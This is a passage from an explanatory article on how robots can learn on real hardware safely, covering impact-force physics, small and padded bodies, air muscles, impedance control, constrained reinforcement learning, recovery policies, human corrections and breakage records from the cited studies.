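If one body is much heavier than the other, μ is close to the mass of the lighter one. A spring compressed by a distance *x* stores energy ½*kx*². At maximum compression this equals ½μ*v*², so *x* = *v*√(μ/*k*). The force is *kx*, which gives

*F* = *v*√(*k*μ).

For example, if a one-kilogram robot forearm hits something much heavier at one metre per second, with a contact stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre, the peak force is 100 newtons, about the weight of a 10 kg object. Making the contact ten times softer reduces the force by a factor of √10, or about 3.2, to 32 newtons. Moving ten times more slowly would reduce the force by a factor of ten. The softer contact also needs more space, because it compresses by 3.2 cm instead of 1 cm. If the padding is thinner than that, it flattens completely and the force rises sharply.

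The same formula shows that shrinking a robot reduces peak force less than energy. If ToddlerBot and the G1 each fell against a 70 kg person at the speeds in the table, with a contact stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre, the peak forces would be about 670 and 2,750 newtons. The G1's fall has 24 times the energy but only about four times the peak force. Both forces are too high for most real falls, because the calculation assumes that the robot's whole mass strikes at once and none of its joints bend.

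The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes contact limits for industrial robots that work beside people, with a maximum force and pressure for each part of the body. The force limits are at most a few hundred newtons, so on this estimate even a falling ToddlerBot could exceed them. Designers can also use the formula to find the maximum safe speed for a moving arm, which is *F*max/√(*k*μ), where *F*max is the force limit for the part of the body at risk. Making the contact ten times softer allows the arm to move about 3.2 times as fast within the same force limit.

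### A small humanoid built at home

Shi and colleagues designed ToddlerBot so that one person could build and repair it at home without special equipment. Full-size humanoids usually need a team of engineers, and often a crane to catch them if they fall. ToddlerBot has 30 motorised joints and a 3D-printed body, and its parts cost less than US$6,000, mostly for motors and computers. The team made it about as small as they could while still fitting a computer and battery into a torso with human proportions. To test the instructions, they asked a computer science student with no hardware experience to build a second robot, and the student finished it in three days.

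The robot survived up to seven falls before something broke. Printing a new part then took 21 minutes, and fitting it and getting the robot running again took another 14. Repairs this quick make breakage much less of a problem. Still, seven falls isn't many for a beginner, since an infant falls that often in about 25 minutes.

A robot's weight doesn't seem to determine how many falls it survives. The Berkeley Humanoid weighs 16 kg, nearly five times as much as ToddlerBot, but survived far more falls with little damage. The tests differed, so the results aren't strictly comparable, but they fit the scaling argument that a smaller body only modestly reduces the energy each kilogram has to absorb. Materials and construction can easily matter more.

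ToddlerBot learned to walk in simulation and to handle objects from recordings of a person guiding its arms. After 60 demonstrations of each task, it moved a toy from a table to a wagon in 90 percent of trials and picked one up from the floor in 75 percent. Its small body supplemented simulation by making it safer to test policies and collect demonstrations on hardware.

### Springs and air-driven muscles

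Mistakes can also do less harm in a larger robot if it has a spring between each motor and the limb it moves, as ANYmal does. The spring lowers both *k* and the effective mass in a collision. A motor that turns 100 times for each turn of the joint adds 10,000 times the inertia of its spinning parts to the limb's own. With a spring in between, the limb can stop when it hits something while the motor keeps turning for a moment.

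Some robots go further and replace the motors with air-driven muscles. Each muscle is a tube that shortens when the air pressure inside it rises. It can only pull, so each joint needs two muscles working against each other. Raising the pressure in both makes the joint stiffer, and lowering it makes the joint softer.

Büchler, Guist and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Play Table Tennis From Scratch using Muscular Robots*, trained an arm with eight of these muscles to make fast strokes. Engineers often protect a learning robot by limiting its speed and acceleration. Those limits are fine for picking up objects, but they can keep a racket from reaching a distant ball in time. The team instead set the range of air pressures so that one muscle in each pair was stretched near the end of the joint's travel, which slowed the arm before it could go too far. The learning software had no safety rules,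 and in one experiment the reward encouraged the robot to hit the ball as hard as it could.

Training used the real arm but no real balls. The team first recorded the flights of 100 balls from a launcher, and the software replayed one for each stroke. It copied the arm's measured position into a simulation, checked whether the racket met the ball and calculated where the ball would go, so nobody had to collect thousands of balls. The policy started with random parameters, and the arm made more than 15,000 strokes for each task, which took about 14 hours including the time to return the arm to its starting position. Training ended because the policy had stopped improving, not because of damage.

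The researchers then tested the arm with real balls. After training to return the ball, it hit 96 percent of 107 balls and got about three-quarters of them back onto the table. After training to smash, it hit 77 percent of 128 balls and returned only 29 percent, but the balls averaged 12 metres per second instead of 5. Human players' smashes are typically faster than 10 metres per second.

This is good evidence that a compliant arm can survive thousands of violent and often random movements. Büchler and colleagues believed that the same commands would damage a conventional arm of similar size, but they didn't test one. The experiment is weaker evidence about people's safety, since nobody stood within reach and the arm hit no real balls during training. The arm is compliant but strong enough to smash a ball. It can still strike a person at high speed, and the formula for peak force depends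 more on speed than on stiffness.

### Soft joints and parts that are meant to break

Some designers accept that a learning robot will break and try to control where it breaks. *Towards an Extremely Robust Baby Robot With Rich Interaction Ability* (Alhakami, Ashley and colleagues, 2024) describes a limb based loosely on a starfish's arm. Its outer part has rigid printed segments joined by soft rubber hinges, which bend when something knocks or squeezes them. A motor in the base curls the outer part by pulling on a fishing line. The team put the parts most likely to fail where they were easy to replace. They also moved the small computers for the cameras from the limb to its base, because the electronics inside an earlier version had made it thick and stiff.

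To test the limb, the team had it learn to point a camera at a printed marker. The limb trained for eight days with little supervision and had one mechanical failure, in a part designed for easy replacement. With all cameras working, the better of two learning algorithms found the marker in an average of 1.06 moves, compared with about 16 for random movement. When the team switched off one or two cameras in each attempt, that algorithm still needed fewer than three moves.

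One failure in eight days is impressive, but the task involved no contact, so it tested whether the limb could withstand its own movements, not whether the soft hinges could protect it from collisions. The team left contact tests for later. Loose wires near the base could also catch on objects in a more cluttered place.

The limb has sensors for electric current and temperature, which the team compared to a sense of pain. These sensors could supply a damage signal, a number measuring how much harm the learner's action did. In these experiments, however, the reward depended only on finding the marker. Separate software used fixed limits to keep the limb from straining itself, and the team planned to relax those limits as the learning algorithms improved.

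### Padding that stiffens on impact

Padding can soften an existing robot's impacts without changing its joints. Ordinary foam has to be thick to absorb a hard blow, but thick padding makes it difficult for a robot to bend. *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a material that is soft when it deforms slowly but stiffens in less than a thousandth of a second when something hits it. Motorcyclists and skiers wear similar materials.

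Stiffening on impact can lower the peak force, even though a higher *k* means more force at a given compression. An ordinary spring pushes back weakly at first and reaches its highest force at full compression. A pad that resists strongly from the start can absorb more energy over the same distance without exceeding that force. In the ideal case, it pushes back with constant force throughout and needs only half the spring's peak force to stop the same object over the same distance. The material also turns much of the energy into heat, so the falling object hardly bounces.

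Wang and colleagues dropped a 5 kg weight from one metre, following a European test for motorcycle clothing. The peak force was 86.8 kilonewtons without padding, 25.8 with a 6 mm layer and 11.2 with a 12 mm layer. In the spring model, the reduction from the 6 mm layer would require a contact about 11 times softer.

Even an ideal pad would need to exert an average force of at least 4.1 kilonewtons to absorb the falling weight's 49 joules within 12 mm, which is far above ISO's limits for contact with people. A person's body would also give way and reduce the force, but a thin pad alone can't make it safe for a heavy, fast-moving robot to hit someone.

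The team decided where to put the padding by simulating 1,300 falls caused by pushes, power cuts, obstacles and slips. Most of the damaging impacts were on the sides of the body and around the joints. They then padded a PM01, a 42 kg humanoid 1.38 metres tall, and made it fall more than 30 times. It lost no function, while the unpadded robot broke down within three falls. The padding reduced the area of the robot's surface under more than 10 megapascals of pressure from about 675 to 143 square centimetres.

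Wang and colleagues also report that the padded robot survived drops from three metres. A 42 kg robot releases about 1,240 joules in such a drop, more than four times as much as when it topples from standing. They give no force measurements for these drops, so the drops are weaker evidence than the repeated falls. Engineers from the robot's manufacturer helped write the paper, so independent tests would be useful.

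The padding also protected the robot's surroundings. When the robot fell onto a floor covered with pressure-sensitive film, the highest pressure was about 42 percent lower with padding. When its arm hit a punching bag, the highest pressure fell by 59 percent. These results suggest that the padding would reduce injuries, but the robot keeps all its weight and strength. It could still trap someone's hand, because the material stays soft when squeezed slowly.

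Padding also works better if the robot lands on it. The team first tried to teach a simulated robot to do this by reinforcement learning alone, but it didn't learn a useful way to fall. They then recorded an expert falling safely in the same protective material and trained the policy to copy those movements. They also rewarded it for landing on body parts that could take the impact, such as the forearms. The robot learned to absorb energy with its knees and arms, much as infants do. The team says handling a wider range of falls will need many more demonstrations.

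### What a forgiving body gives up

A small robot can't do many of the jobs people want from a large one. ToddlerBot can lift about 1.5 kg, which is a lot for its weight but less than a full two-litre bottle. It can't reach a kitchen counter or practise with most full-size tools and furniture. Shi and colleagues say that researchers can give it smaller objects instead. This works for studying how robots learn, but the smaller objects differ in weight and shape from those the robot would find in a home.

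ToddlerBot's small motors also limit how fast and forcefully it can move, and they overheat. In an endurance test, the robot stepped in place for up to 19 minutes without falling, but it fell more often as its motors warmed up. The heat changed how the motors responded, and the policy had not been trained with hot motors.

Soft bodies have trouble carrying weight as they get larger. Wang and colleagues consider fully soft humanoids impractical at human size because they would struggle to support themselves, move precisely and stay cool. Inflatable bodies cushion impacts well but are bulky and trap heat from the motors. The team therefore prefers a rigid frame with a soft covering, like a skeleton under muscle and fat. Alhakami and colleagues also chose a mix of rigid and soft parts, because fully soft robots lose dexterity and power.

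Another drawback of Büchler and colleagues' muscular arm was its imprecision, though its soft muscles made early learning safer. The balls it returned landed in a wide scatter around the target, and friction in the cables connecting its muscles to its joints made accurate movement harder. Rigid robots have since gone further at table tennis. According to *Diff-Muscle* (2026), Google DeepMind has reached human-level play with a conventional six-jointed arm, and another group has had a Unitree G1 hit several balls in a row. *Diff-Muscle* itself deals with muscle-driven table tennis, but tests its method on a computer model of a human upper body.

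Ease of modelling is the loss that matters most when choosing between training methods. An air muscle responds differently as it warms up and wears out, and its behaviour depends on what it was doing a moment earlier. Büchler and colleagues found simulating their arm infeasible, so they simulated only the ball. A robot with such muscles may therefore have to do much of its learning on hardware, where every attempt takes real time.

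Small rigid robots avoid this problem. Shi and colleagues measured one motor of each of the five types in ToddlerBot, and the results were accurate enough to reuse on a second robot. Padding has a similar advantage because it hardly affects how a robot moves until something hits it. Researchers can train either kind of robot in simulation and still have a safer body for the first real attempts. Air muscles are harder to combine with simulation, so they are worth using only if their extra safety justifies the additional practice on hardware.

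## Limiting a full-strength robot while it practises

Researchers can also train the robot that will do the work and limit what it can do while it learns. Its skills then don't have to carry over from a simulator or a weaker body, and it learns about contact by touching real things. This is most useful for tasks that involve friction, cables or soft materials, which are hard to simulate. Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) point out in *SafeExplorer* that reinforcement learning often produces its best policies when it trains directly on the final task.

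The robot keeps enough strength to do damage, so software, another machine or a person has to limit it. Some limits make each mistake less harmful, which lowers *D*. Others stop many unsafe actions before the robot carries them out, which lowers *p* even while the learner is a beginner.

### Limiting how hard the robot can push

A motor under ordinary position control pushes harder and harder until the arm reaches the position in its command. If a table is in the way, the force can build up to the most that the motor can produce. Impedance control is software that makes the arm respond to contact as if a spring and a damper connected its hand to a target point. Zhang, Solak and colleagues (2024), in *SRL-VIC*, used the rule

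*F* = *Kx* + *Bv*,

where *F* is the force at the hand, *x* is the distance from the hand to the target (the offset) and *v* is the target's velocity minus the hand's. *K* is the stiffness of the imaginary spring and *B* is the strength of the damper.

When the hand presses on something that doesn't move, *v* is zero and the force is *K* times *x*, so limiting the offset limits the force. With a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre and a maximum offset of 1 cm, the arm can press with at most 10 newtons, about the weight of a litre of water. If the policy sets a target 20 cm below the surface of a table, the software moves the target back to 1 cm from the hand. An untrained network can therefore produce random targets without making the arm press harder than 10 newtons.

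Damping adds a little to this force. At that stiffness, the *SRL-VIC* controller's damping coefficient, *B*, is about 45 newtons for each metre per second. If a wall stops the hand while the target moves on at 0.1 metres per second, the damper adds about 4.5 newtons until the target reaches its maximum offset and stops. When the target stays still, the damper slows the hand.

Speed matters more, because a moving arm has momentum that the software can't remove instantly. The collision formula *v*√(*k*μ) gives a rough estimate of the peak force. If an arm with an effective mass of 4 kg hits something much heavier at 0.25 metres per second, with a contact stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre, the peak force is 50 newtons, five times the limit for steady pressing. Engineers therefore have to limit speed as well as offset. In their survey of safe learning for contact tasks, Zhang and colleagues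 recommend separate limits on the size of the force, how fast it rises and its total effect over time. Some controllers also keep an energy budget, which caps the energy of an impact and stops the force from building up when signals arrive late.

A gentle arm may be too weak to do its job, so *SRL-VIC* let the policy adjust the arm's stiffness. The robot felt its way through a maze without a camera, a task modelled on laying electric cables inside walls. At each step the policy chose a movement of up to 3 cm in each of two directions and a stiffness between 300 and 1,000 newtons per metre. A full 3 cm offset in one direction therefore allows a steady force of 9 to 30 newtons. In simulation, variable stiffness balanced safety and success better than a fixed stiffness of either 300 or 1,000. The policy then worked on a real arm without further training.

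These limits hold whatever the policy has learned, but they don't account for what the robot is holding. A 10-newton push from a blunt tool is harmless in most places, but the same push from a knife can cut someone.

### A limit on average harm

Designers can also build safety into the goal of learning. In constrained reinforcement learning, the learner looks for the policy that satisfies

maximize E[ Σₜ γᵗ *r*ₜ ] subject to E[ Σₜ γᵗ *c*ₜ ] ≤ *d*.

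Here *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t*, and *c*ₜ is the cost, which might be 1 when the robot falls and 0 otherwise. As before, γ makes later steps count for less. The limit *d* is the most harm the designer will accept in an average attempt.

Many algorithms enforce the limit by subtracting a penalty from the reward, equal to the amount of harm multiplied by a weight that is adjusted during training. The weight rises when the robot causes more harm than the limit allows, which makes safe behaviour more worthwhile, and falls when the robot causes less, which lets the learner take more risks.

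A limit on the average still permits single accidents. A robot limited to an average of 0.05 falls per attempt can fall about 50 times in a thousand attempts. Counting falls also treats a fall onto a mat as equal to a fall down the stairs. If the limit is on average damage instead, a long run of harmless attempts can offset one disaster. A robot that does 100 units of damage in one attempt and none in the other 999 averages only 0.1 units per attempt.

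The learner also has to cause some harm to find out which actions to avoid, and it may exceed the limit in the process. Daneshmand and colleagues tested two well-known constrained algorithms, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, on three simulated robots with a limit of 0.05 falls per attempt. Both algorithms kept to the limit on HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner that moves only in a plane, but exceeded it on two four-legged robots, Ant and a model of the commercial Unitree Go1.

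With CPO, the Go1 was still falling 0.96 times per attempt at the end of training, about 19 times the limit. It fell roughly 37,000 times in all, compared with 17,000 with PPO, a standard algorithm with no safety limit. Daneshmand and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but they matched the settings and kept some default features that favoured the constrained algorithms. On Ant, CPO did well by one measure, with far fewer falls than PPO.

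Constrained learning therefore suits harms that average out, such as energy use or gear wear, but is less suitable when one accident would end the project.

### Ruling out unsafe directions

A stricter approach requires the robot to stay within its limits at every step. Liu, Tateo and colleagues described one such method, ATACOM ("acting on the tangent space of the constraint manifold"), in Robohub's *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021). ATACOM reinterprets the learner's commands so that they can only move the robot in permitted directions.

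The simplest case is a single joint whose angle *q* must not go above 1 radian. ATACOM adds an extra number μ that measures how much room is left and is linked to the angle by

*q* − 1 + ½μ² = 0.

At the limit μ is zero, and it grows as the joint moves away. Each permitted angle and its value of μ together mark a point on a curve, and ATACOM turns every command into a movement along this curve. With the projection that Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks*, adopted, a command for speed *a* produces an actual speed of

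*a* × μ² / (1 + μ²).

At 0 radians, the joint moves at 67 percent of the commanded speed. At 0.9 radians it moves at 17 percent, at 0.99 radians at 2 percent, and at the limit it stops. Because commands have less effect the closer the joint gets to the limit, the learner can explore at random with any standard algorithm. Liu and colleagues later changed the formula for μ so that commands far from the limit keep almost their full effect. With many joints and rules, the curve becomes a surface with more dimensions (the constraint manifold), and the permitted directions are those that run along it.

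This would work perfectly if the controller could adjust its commands continuously, but a real controller updates them at intervals, and a short straight step along a curved surface ends slightly off it. These errors add up, so ATACOM includes a correction that pulls the robot back towards the surface. Liu, Tateo and colleagues admitted that violations never reach zero, although a faster controller can make them as small as the designer wants. They thought this mattered little in practice because real robots have noisy sensors and imperfect motors anyway. An engineer can allow for these small violations by setting the controller's limits slightly inside the real ones.

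They also acknowledged that safety at each step doesn't guarantee safety in the long run. They compared the problem to that of an animal that dodges every predator but ends up surrounded. Similarly, a robot could keep its distance from a person at every moment and still get trapped between that person and a wall.

The first tests used simulated robot arms playing air hockey, which had to avoid hitting the edges of the table. Liu and colleagues extended the method in 2022 to wheeled robots and to obstacles that move by themselves. To keep robots away from people, they trained a neural network to estimate the distance from any point to a human body in a given pose. The rules then kept several points on the robot at least a set distance from the body. The team trained a controller in simulation, then ran it on a TIAGo++, a wheeled robot with two arms. While bringing a person a cup of water,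 the robot kept the cup upright and avoided the person when they reached across for an orange. Because the policy was already trained, this test is weaker evidence of how safe a robot would be near people while it is still learning.

### Letting another policy take over

A recovery policy overrides the learner's commands only when the robot is in danger. Google's robotics researchers tried this on a real four-legged robot, as Yang (2022) explained in *Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World*. They defined a set of warning states, in which the robot's body was too low or tilted too far but the recovery policy could still steady it. Whenever the robot entered one of these states, the recovery policy took over. A rough model of the robot then predicted its next movements, and the learner got control back only if the predicted states were all safe. The learner also lost some reward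 for each takeover, to discourage it from entering warning states.

The robot learned a low-energy gait and a narrow, catwalk-like gait from scratch without falling. During training on the low-energy gait, use of the recovery policy dropped from 20 percent to almost zero. Balancing on two diagonally opposite legs was much harder. The robot started that task with a policy already trained in simulation, but it still fell four times during real practice, and use of the recovery policy dropped only from 82.5 to 67.5 percent. Even so, it could hop up to four times on two legs after this practice, compared with once before.

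This is strong evidence that a real robot can learn to walk with few or no falls, but the learner had a lot of help. It chose only settings such as stepping rate and foot placement, and a conventional controller computed the motor torques. The team also ran a random policy on the real robot beforehand and adjusted the warning states to make sure the recovery policy could prevent falls.

Takeovers can also mislead the learning algorithm. Suppose a learner leans too far forward, but the recovery policy saves the robot and the attempt earns a high reward. An algorithm that assumes the learner chose every action will credit the learner with the rescue. The usual correction compares how likely the learner and the recovery policy each were to choose an action. This doesn't work if the recovery policy always takes the same action in a given state, because the calculation needs a spread of probabilities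 over possible actions.

Daneshmand and colleagues designed SafeExplorer to avoid this problem. It is a modified version of PPO that gives the learner credit only for what it did itself. In slightly simplified notation, it adjusts the learner's policy π in the direction

E[ *R* × Σₜ *m*ₜ ∇log π(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ) ].

*R* is the total reward for the attempt, and ∇log π(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ) is the change to the network that would make action *a*ₜ more likely in state *s*ₜ. The factor *m*ₜ is 1 when the learner was in control and 0 when the recovery policy was. The recovery policy's actions therefore add nothing to the sum, though a takeover can still raise or lower *R*. The team proved that this formula is correct on average for the reward the two policies earn together, assuming the recovery policy stays fixed while the learner changes.

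SafeExplorer also trains the learner to copy the recovery policy, but only when a rescue worked. The region where the learner has control starts small and grows during training. The table gives each simulated robot's average number of falls over ten training runs. The last column also includes falls from when the recovery policy was learning.

| Simulated robot | Falls with PPO | Falls with SafeExplorer | Reduction | Reduction including recovery training |
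|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,899 | 15 | 255 times | 21.3 times |
| Ant | 37,600 | 866 | 43 times | 2.0 times |
| Go1 | 17,458 | 830 | 21 times | 2.8 times |

The last column makes the method look much less impressive. By this count, Ant must have fallen roughly 18,000 times while its recovery policy was learning to save it. Researchers can avoid repeating these falls by reusing the same recovery policy, or avoid them entirely by using a controller that engineers wrote by hand.

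SafeExplorer reached the target reward on Ant in all ten runs, even though 8.7 percent of takeovers there ended in a fall. None of the five rival methods reached it in any run. With one of them, which handled takeovers in the same way as Google's method, the robot fell about 55,000 times, more than with PPO. That rival shared only its handling of takeovers with Google's method, so its failure doesn't contradict the results on Google's real robot. Copying only successful rescues seems to explain SafeExplorer's success, because versions without this feature reached the target in at most two of ten runs.

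A poor enough recovery policy is worse than none. On another simulated robot, weak recovery policies led to about three times as many falls as PPO without one. Daneshmand and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how often a recovery policy succeeds before training starts. They tested SafeExplorer only in simulation and don't claim it is practical on hardware. Few real robots could survive the 830 falls it needed on the simulated Go1.

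### An arm that holds the learner up

A second machine can also protect the robot. Laboratories usually hang a learning humanoid from a fixed frame, which drags on the robot and restricts its movement. Hu, Shi and colleagues replaced the frame with a robot arm in *Robot Trains Robot* (2025). Four elastic ropes connected the arm to the shoulders of ToddlerBot, the 3.4 kg humanoid, as it walked on a treadmill.

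A sensor on the arm measured how hard the humanoid pulled. The arm moved with horizontal pulls so that the robot could move around freely, but the arm controlled its own height. It came down by 2 cm over 50,000 training steps, and by the end it was supporting almost none of the robot's weight. If the robot tilted too far or pulled hard to one side, the system treated this as a failure, and the arm lifted the robot back to its starting position so that nobody had to do this by hand.

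The arm and treadmill also supplied information for the reward. A robot on a treadmill hardly moves relative to the room, so its walking speed is hard to measure directly. The treadmill adjusted its speed to keep the robot upright and in place, and the software used the treadmill's speed to estimate how fast the robot was walking.

The policy had already practised in 1,000 simulated environments with different physical settings. A neural network had learned to summarise each environment's settings as a list of numbers, which the policy used to adapt its movements. On the real robot, the team kept the policy fixed and adjusted only the list. After 20 minutes of real practice, the robot walked about twice as fast as it had before. In a test at 0.15 metres per second, the average vertical force on the arm was 0.95 newtons, compared with 3.65 before the real practice. The robot weighs about 33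 newtons, so it was leaning on the arm very little.

Hu and colleagues also tested whether the lowering schedule was necessary. When the arm stayed high throughout training, the robot could lean on it and its reward rose quickly, but its performance collapsed when they lowered the arm for the test. When the arm was low from the start, the robot fell often and learned more slowly. An arm that didn't move sideways kept pulling the robot back. Each comparison used only three runs per method, but the pattern makes sense, since a robot learns to depend on support that never decreases.

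In a second experiment, the robot hung from the arm and learned to swing by moving its legs. The team skipped simulation because the ropes were hard to model. To make the task easier, they let only the hips, knees and ankles move and made both legs move the same way. The robot learned to swing from scratch in 15 minutes. It did best when the arm helped for part of the training by moving in time with the swing. It also did better when the arm sometimes worked against the swing than when the arm stayed still.

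These experiments don't show that the method is safe for a full-strength humanoid. Hu and colleagues chose ToddlerBot partly because it could practise unattended without damaging itself or its surroundings, so its small body provided much of the safety. Their arm can carry only 5 kg. For larger robots they suggest an industrial arm or an overhead crane with force sensors, but they haven't tested either. They also had to design the training schedule by hand for each task.

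### Starting from demonstrations

A robot arm that starts with random movements may never complete a task such as plugging in a cable, and then it gets no reward to learn from. If a task takes ten correct movements in a row and a random movement is right one time in four, the robot would succeed about once in a million attempts. If a person first guides it through the task a few times, the robot starts with examples of success and can spend most of its time trying small variations on them.

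In *Learning Sparse Control Tasks from Pixels by Latent Nearest-Neighbor-Guided Explorations*, Zhao, Topcu and colleagues (2023) gave a robot a bonus when its current camera image matched an image from a demonstration closely enough. The bonus was larger for matches nearer the end of the task. A real arm learned tasks from scratch this way with a handful of demonstrations and a few hours of training.

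Demonstrations show the robot what success looks like, but they contain few examples of how to recover when something goes wrong. A person can provide these by watching the robot practise and taking over when it is about to fail. Luo, Xu and colleagues used this approach in HIL-SERL (*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). It builds on *SERL* (2024), a free software package for robot learning that includes an impedance controller for contact tasks. As *UniIntervene++* (2026) explains, HIL-SERL stores demonstrations separately from the robot's own practice and saves each human correction in both stores. HIL-SERL's algorithm can learn from actions the robot didn't choose, so takeovers don't cause the problem that SafeExplorer was designed to fix.

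The takeovers prevent some accidents and make practice more efficient. *BEE* (2026) notes that they happen in states where the robot is likely to fail and supply corrections it would rarely discover alone. Newer systems follow much the same procedure. In *ReF-HIL* (2026), a person first gives a real UR5e arm 20 successful demonstrations of each of five tasks, including precise assembly and handling soft objects. The arm then practises by itself, and the person corrects it with a SpaceMouse, a knob that can be pushed, pulled and twisted in any direction.

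People also make mistakes when they take over. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) presents SiLRI, which allows for this by modelling how people behave in each situation and adjusting how closely the robot imitates them. The problem is worse for humanoids with many-fingered hands. *ROVE* (2026) points out that the operator and the robot are often misaligned at the moment of takeover, so the first part of a correction may be the operator adjusting to the robot. *Hand-in-the-Loop* (2026) offers a milder alternative to a full takeover, in which the policy stays mostly in control and the operator adds small corrections to its movements.

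Supervising the robot also takes a lot of a person's time. *UniIntervene++* gives most of this work to a second learned system, which decides when to step in, what to do and when to give control back, with a person as backup. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) criticises HIL-SERL and similar methods for making the robot learn a whole task by reinforcement learning when the task could be split into stages.

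A person can't prevent every accident by taking control of the robot. Reacting takes about a quarter of a second, and an arm moving at half a metre per second travels more than 12 cm in that time. People can stop slow mistakes, such as a part starting to jam, but reducing the harm from sudden collisions requires an automatic limit on force or speed.

### Knowing what is dangerous

The main objection to all these methods is that someone has to know in advance what is dangerous, as with the robot helicopter's override. For SafeExplorer, for example, designers have to define a safe region for each robot.

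Supporters reply that engineers already know a great deal about robots. In a Robohub article, Liu, Tateo and colleagues argued that a robot's shape and mechanics are often known, and that engineers can write rules such as joint limits and collision avoidance as equations. Making a robot discover these by breaking itself would be wasteful. This argument is convincing for a fixed arm in a tidy workspace, where most accidents involve hitting something or pressing too hard. It is weaker in a home, where a robot might put a plastic bowl on a hot stove without breaking any rule about force or distance.

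A guard can also learn to recognise danger from examples. In *Bresa*, Zhang, Solak and Ajoudani (2025) trained a network on the maze task to predict whether a movement would produce a force above 30 newtons. The network first learned from 50,000 simulated examples, about 6,000 of which broke the limit. *Bresa* checks for risk throughout each movement, rather than once per decision as earlier systems did, because a movement that looks safe at the start can become dangerous partway through. It switches to a recovery policy as soon as the predicted risk gets too high.

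Over 500 simulated training attempts, this reduced the average number of violations from 271 to 166 and increased the number of successes from about 10 to 82. After longer training, the best policy completed ten runs on a real arm without a violation, even with extra obstacles and a person pushing the arm with a stick. But training the guard first required thousands of simulated violations, and a third of the later training attempts, also in simulation, still ended in one. The designers also had to choose the 30-newton limit, so the guard learned to predict a danger they had already identified.

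Large models trained on language and images may eventually help with dangers that nobody has listed. The survey by Zhang and colleagues describes systems that could turn an instruction such as "avoid pressing the painted surface" into limits for the controller. The survey also warns that these models still estimate forces and tolerances poorly, partly because there are few recordings of robots failing or nearly failing during contact.

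## What learning on real hardware costs in time and breakage

Simulators, weak bodies and guards all take work to build, and that work is worthwhile only if unprotected practice on the real robot takes a lot of time or causes a lot of damage. Many researchers think it does. *Toward Reliable Sim-to-Real Predictability for MoE-based Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) gives the usual view that learning directly on four-legged robots takes far too much experience and can damage the hardware. It also notes that training in simulation has enabled such robots to reach 3.9 metres per second. Other researchers reply that cheap robots and efficient algorithms now let an untrained robot learn to walk on hardware in about an hour.

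### An hour on the Open Ant

Lupu and colleagues designed the Open Ant so that people accustomed to simulators could run this kind of experiment. Its parts cost about US$2,200, not counting plastic for the 3D printer, and a version with weaker motors costs about US$500. Assembly takes two to five hours. The robot runs off a wall socket, so training doesn't have to stop for battery charging.

The team tested two learning algorithms in trials of 80 minutes. The simpler one, SARSA(λ), estimates how much reward will follow each action in each situation and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. When a reward arrives, earlier actions also get credit, but less the older they are. With the team's settings, an action from nine seconds ago gets half as much as the latest one. The other algorithm, Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), trains neural networks and learns repeatedly from stored experience.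 Haarnoja and colleagues used a version of SAC on their Minitaur.

In all five SARSA(λ) trials, the robot was walking at 2 to 4 centimetres per second within about an hour. Even at the higher speed, it takes almost four seconds to travel the width of its 15 cm body. SAC also produced steady walking in all ten of its trials, five on each version of the robot.

The Open Ant picked a new action every half second, so an hour of SARSA(λ) contains only 7,200 decisions. Two-legged robots in simulation typically need tens of millions of interactions. One reason for the difference is that the Open Ant's task is easier. It has four legs and a low body, and can even walk on its back if its knees have their full range. Another reason is that the designers wrote eight short movements, inspired by how animals and other four-legged robots walk, so SARSA(λ) only had to learn when to use each one.

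The team also used a simulator to choose the settings for SARSA(λ), trying 100 combinations ten times each. At 80 minutes a run, those thousand runs would have taken a real robot 56 days of nonstop running. One hour is therefore the time for a single successful run, and finding an algorithm that succeeds can take many more hours.

The robot's performance also occasionally dropped almost to zero before recovering, and Lupu and colleagues don't know why. Somebody had to stay nearby to untangle the cables. They needed untangling more often with SAC, although the robot also moved more with SAC.

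Beginners could still get results quickly. At a winter school in Malaysia, 20 people in five teams had three days with the robots. Most had little robotics experience, but every team trained a policy and then got it to work on the physical robot.

### What broke on the Open Ant

The 15 trials total 20 hours of practice, during which one leg broke. The team repaired it within ten minutes and continued the trial. The table includes this break and the other faults that appeared during the robot's development.

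| Part | Fault | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Foot | Tip wore away from repeated impacts | Soft printed "socks" |
| Hip cover | Fractured under the stress of walking | Stronger connection |
| Leg shell | Gave way when a person overloaded it | Internal ribs |
| Leg housing | Cracked from accumulated stress | Stronger connection |
| Cheaper motor | Excess glue got inside and plastic gears wore down | Metal gears in the standard version |
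| Outer shell | Cracked | Tighter screws |
| Whole leg | Broke during a learning trial | Ten-minute repair |
| Power plug | Lost contact when the robot shook | Direct wiring |

People caused or contributed to several of these faults. Someone had overloaded the leg shell by hand, someone had used too much glue, and the leg that broke during learning was missing a screw. Random movements stressed all the parts, but careful assembly would have prevented some of the damage.

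The power fault was easy to fix but hard to find. The robot kept briefly losing contact with its computer, and the team needed an oscilloscope to discover that the supply voltage dipped each time. A laboratory without that equipment or knowledge could take days to find a fault like a loose plug.

Strong motors prevented other damage. The team estimates that a knee needs 0.66 newton-metres of torque when the robot stands on two bent legs, and the standard motor can supply 0.82 continuously. The cheaper version is lighter and needs 0.54, but its motor can supply 0.28, which explains the overheating.

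One broken leg in 20 hours is a good record, but most of the other faults had appeared earlier, and the team had strengthened the robot in response. A laboratory that builds its own robot can expect a similar period of breaking and redesigning it before learning becomes this reliable.

### Learning with damaged parts

Breakage matters less if a robot can keep learning after it happens. In *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Tasks with a Parallel Soft Robot*, Avtges, Ketchum and colleagues (2025) tested this on a platform that tilts to balance a sliding puck. The platform rests on six flexible printed tubes, each with a pattern of gaps that makes it lengthen or shorten when a motor twists it. The tubes change with use. One with about 80 hours of wear was 12 mm shorter than a new one and stretched 12 percent farther for the same twist.

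The robot learned each task in a single episode, with no resets and no data from simulation or earlier runs. Walls kept the puck on the platform, but the puck could get stuck in a corner, and then the robot learned almost nothing more.

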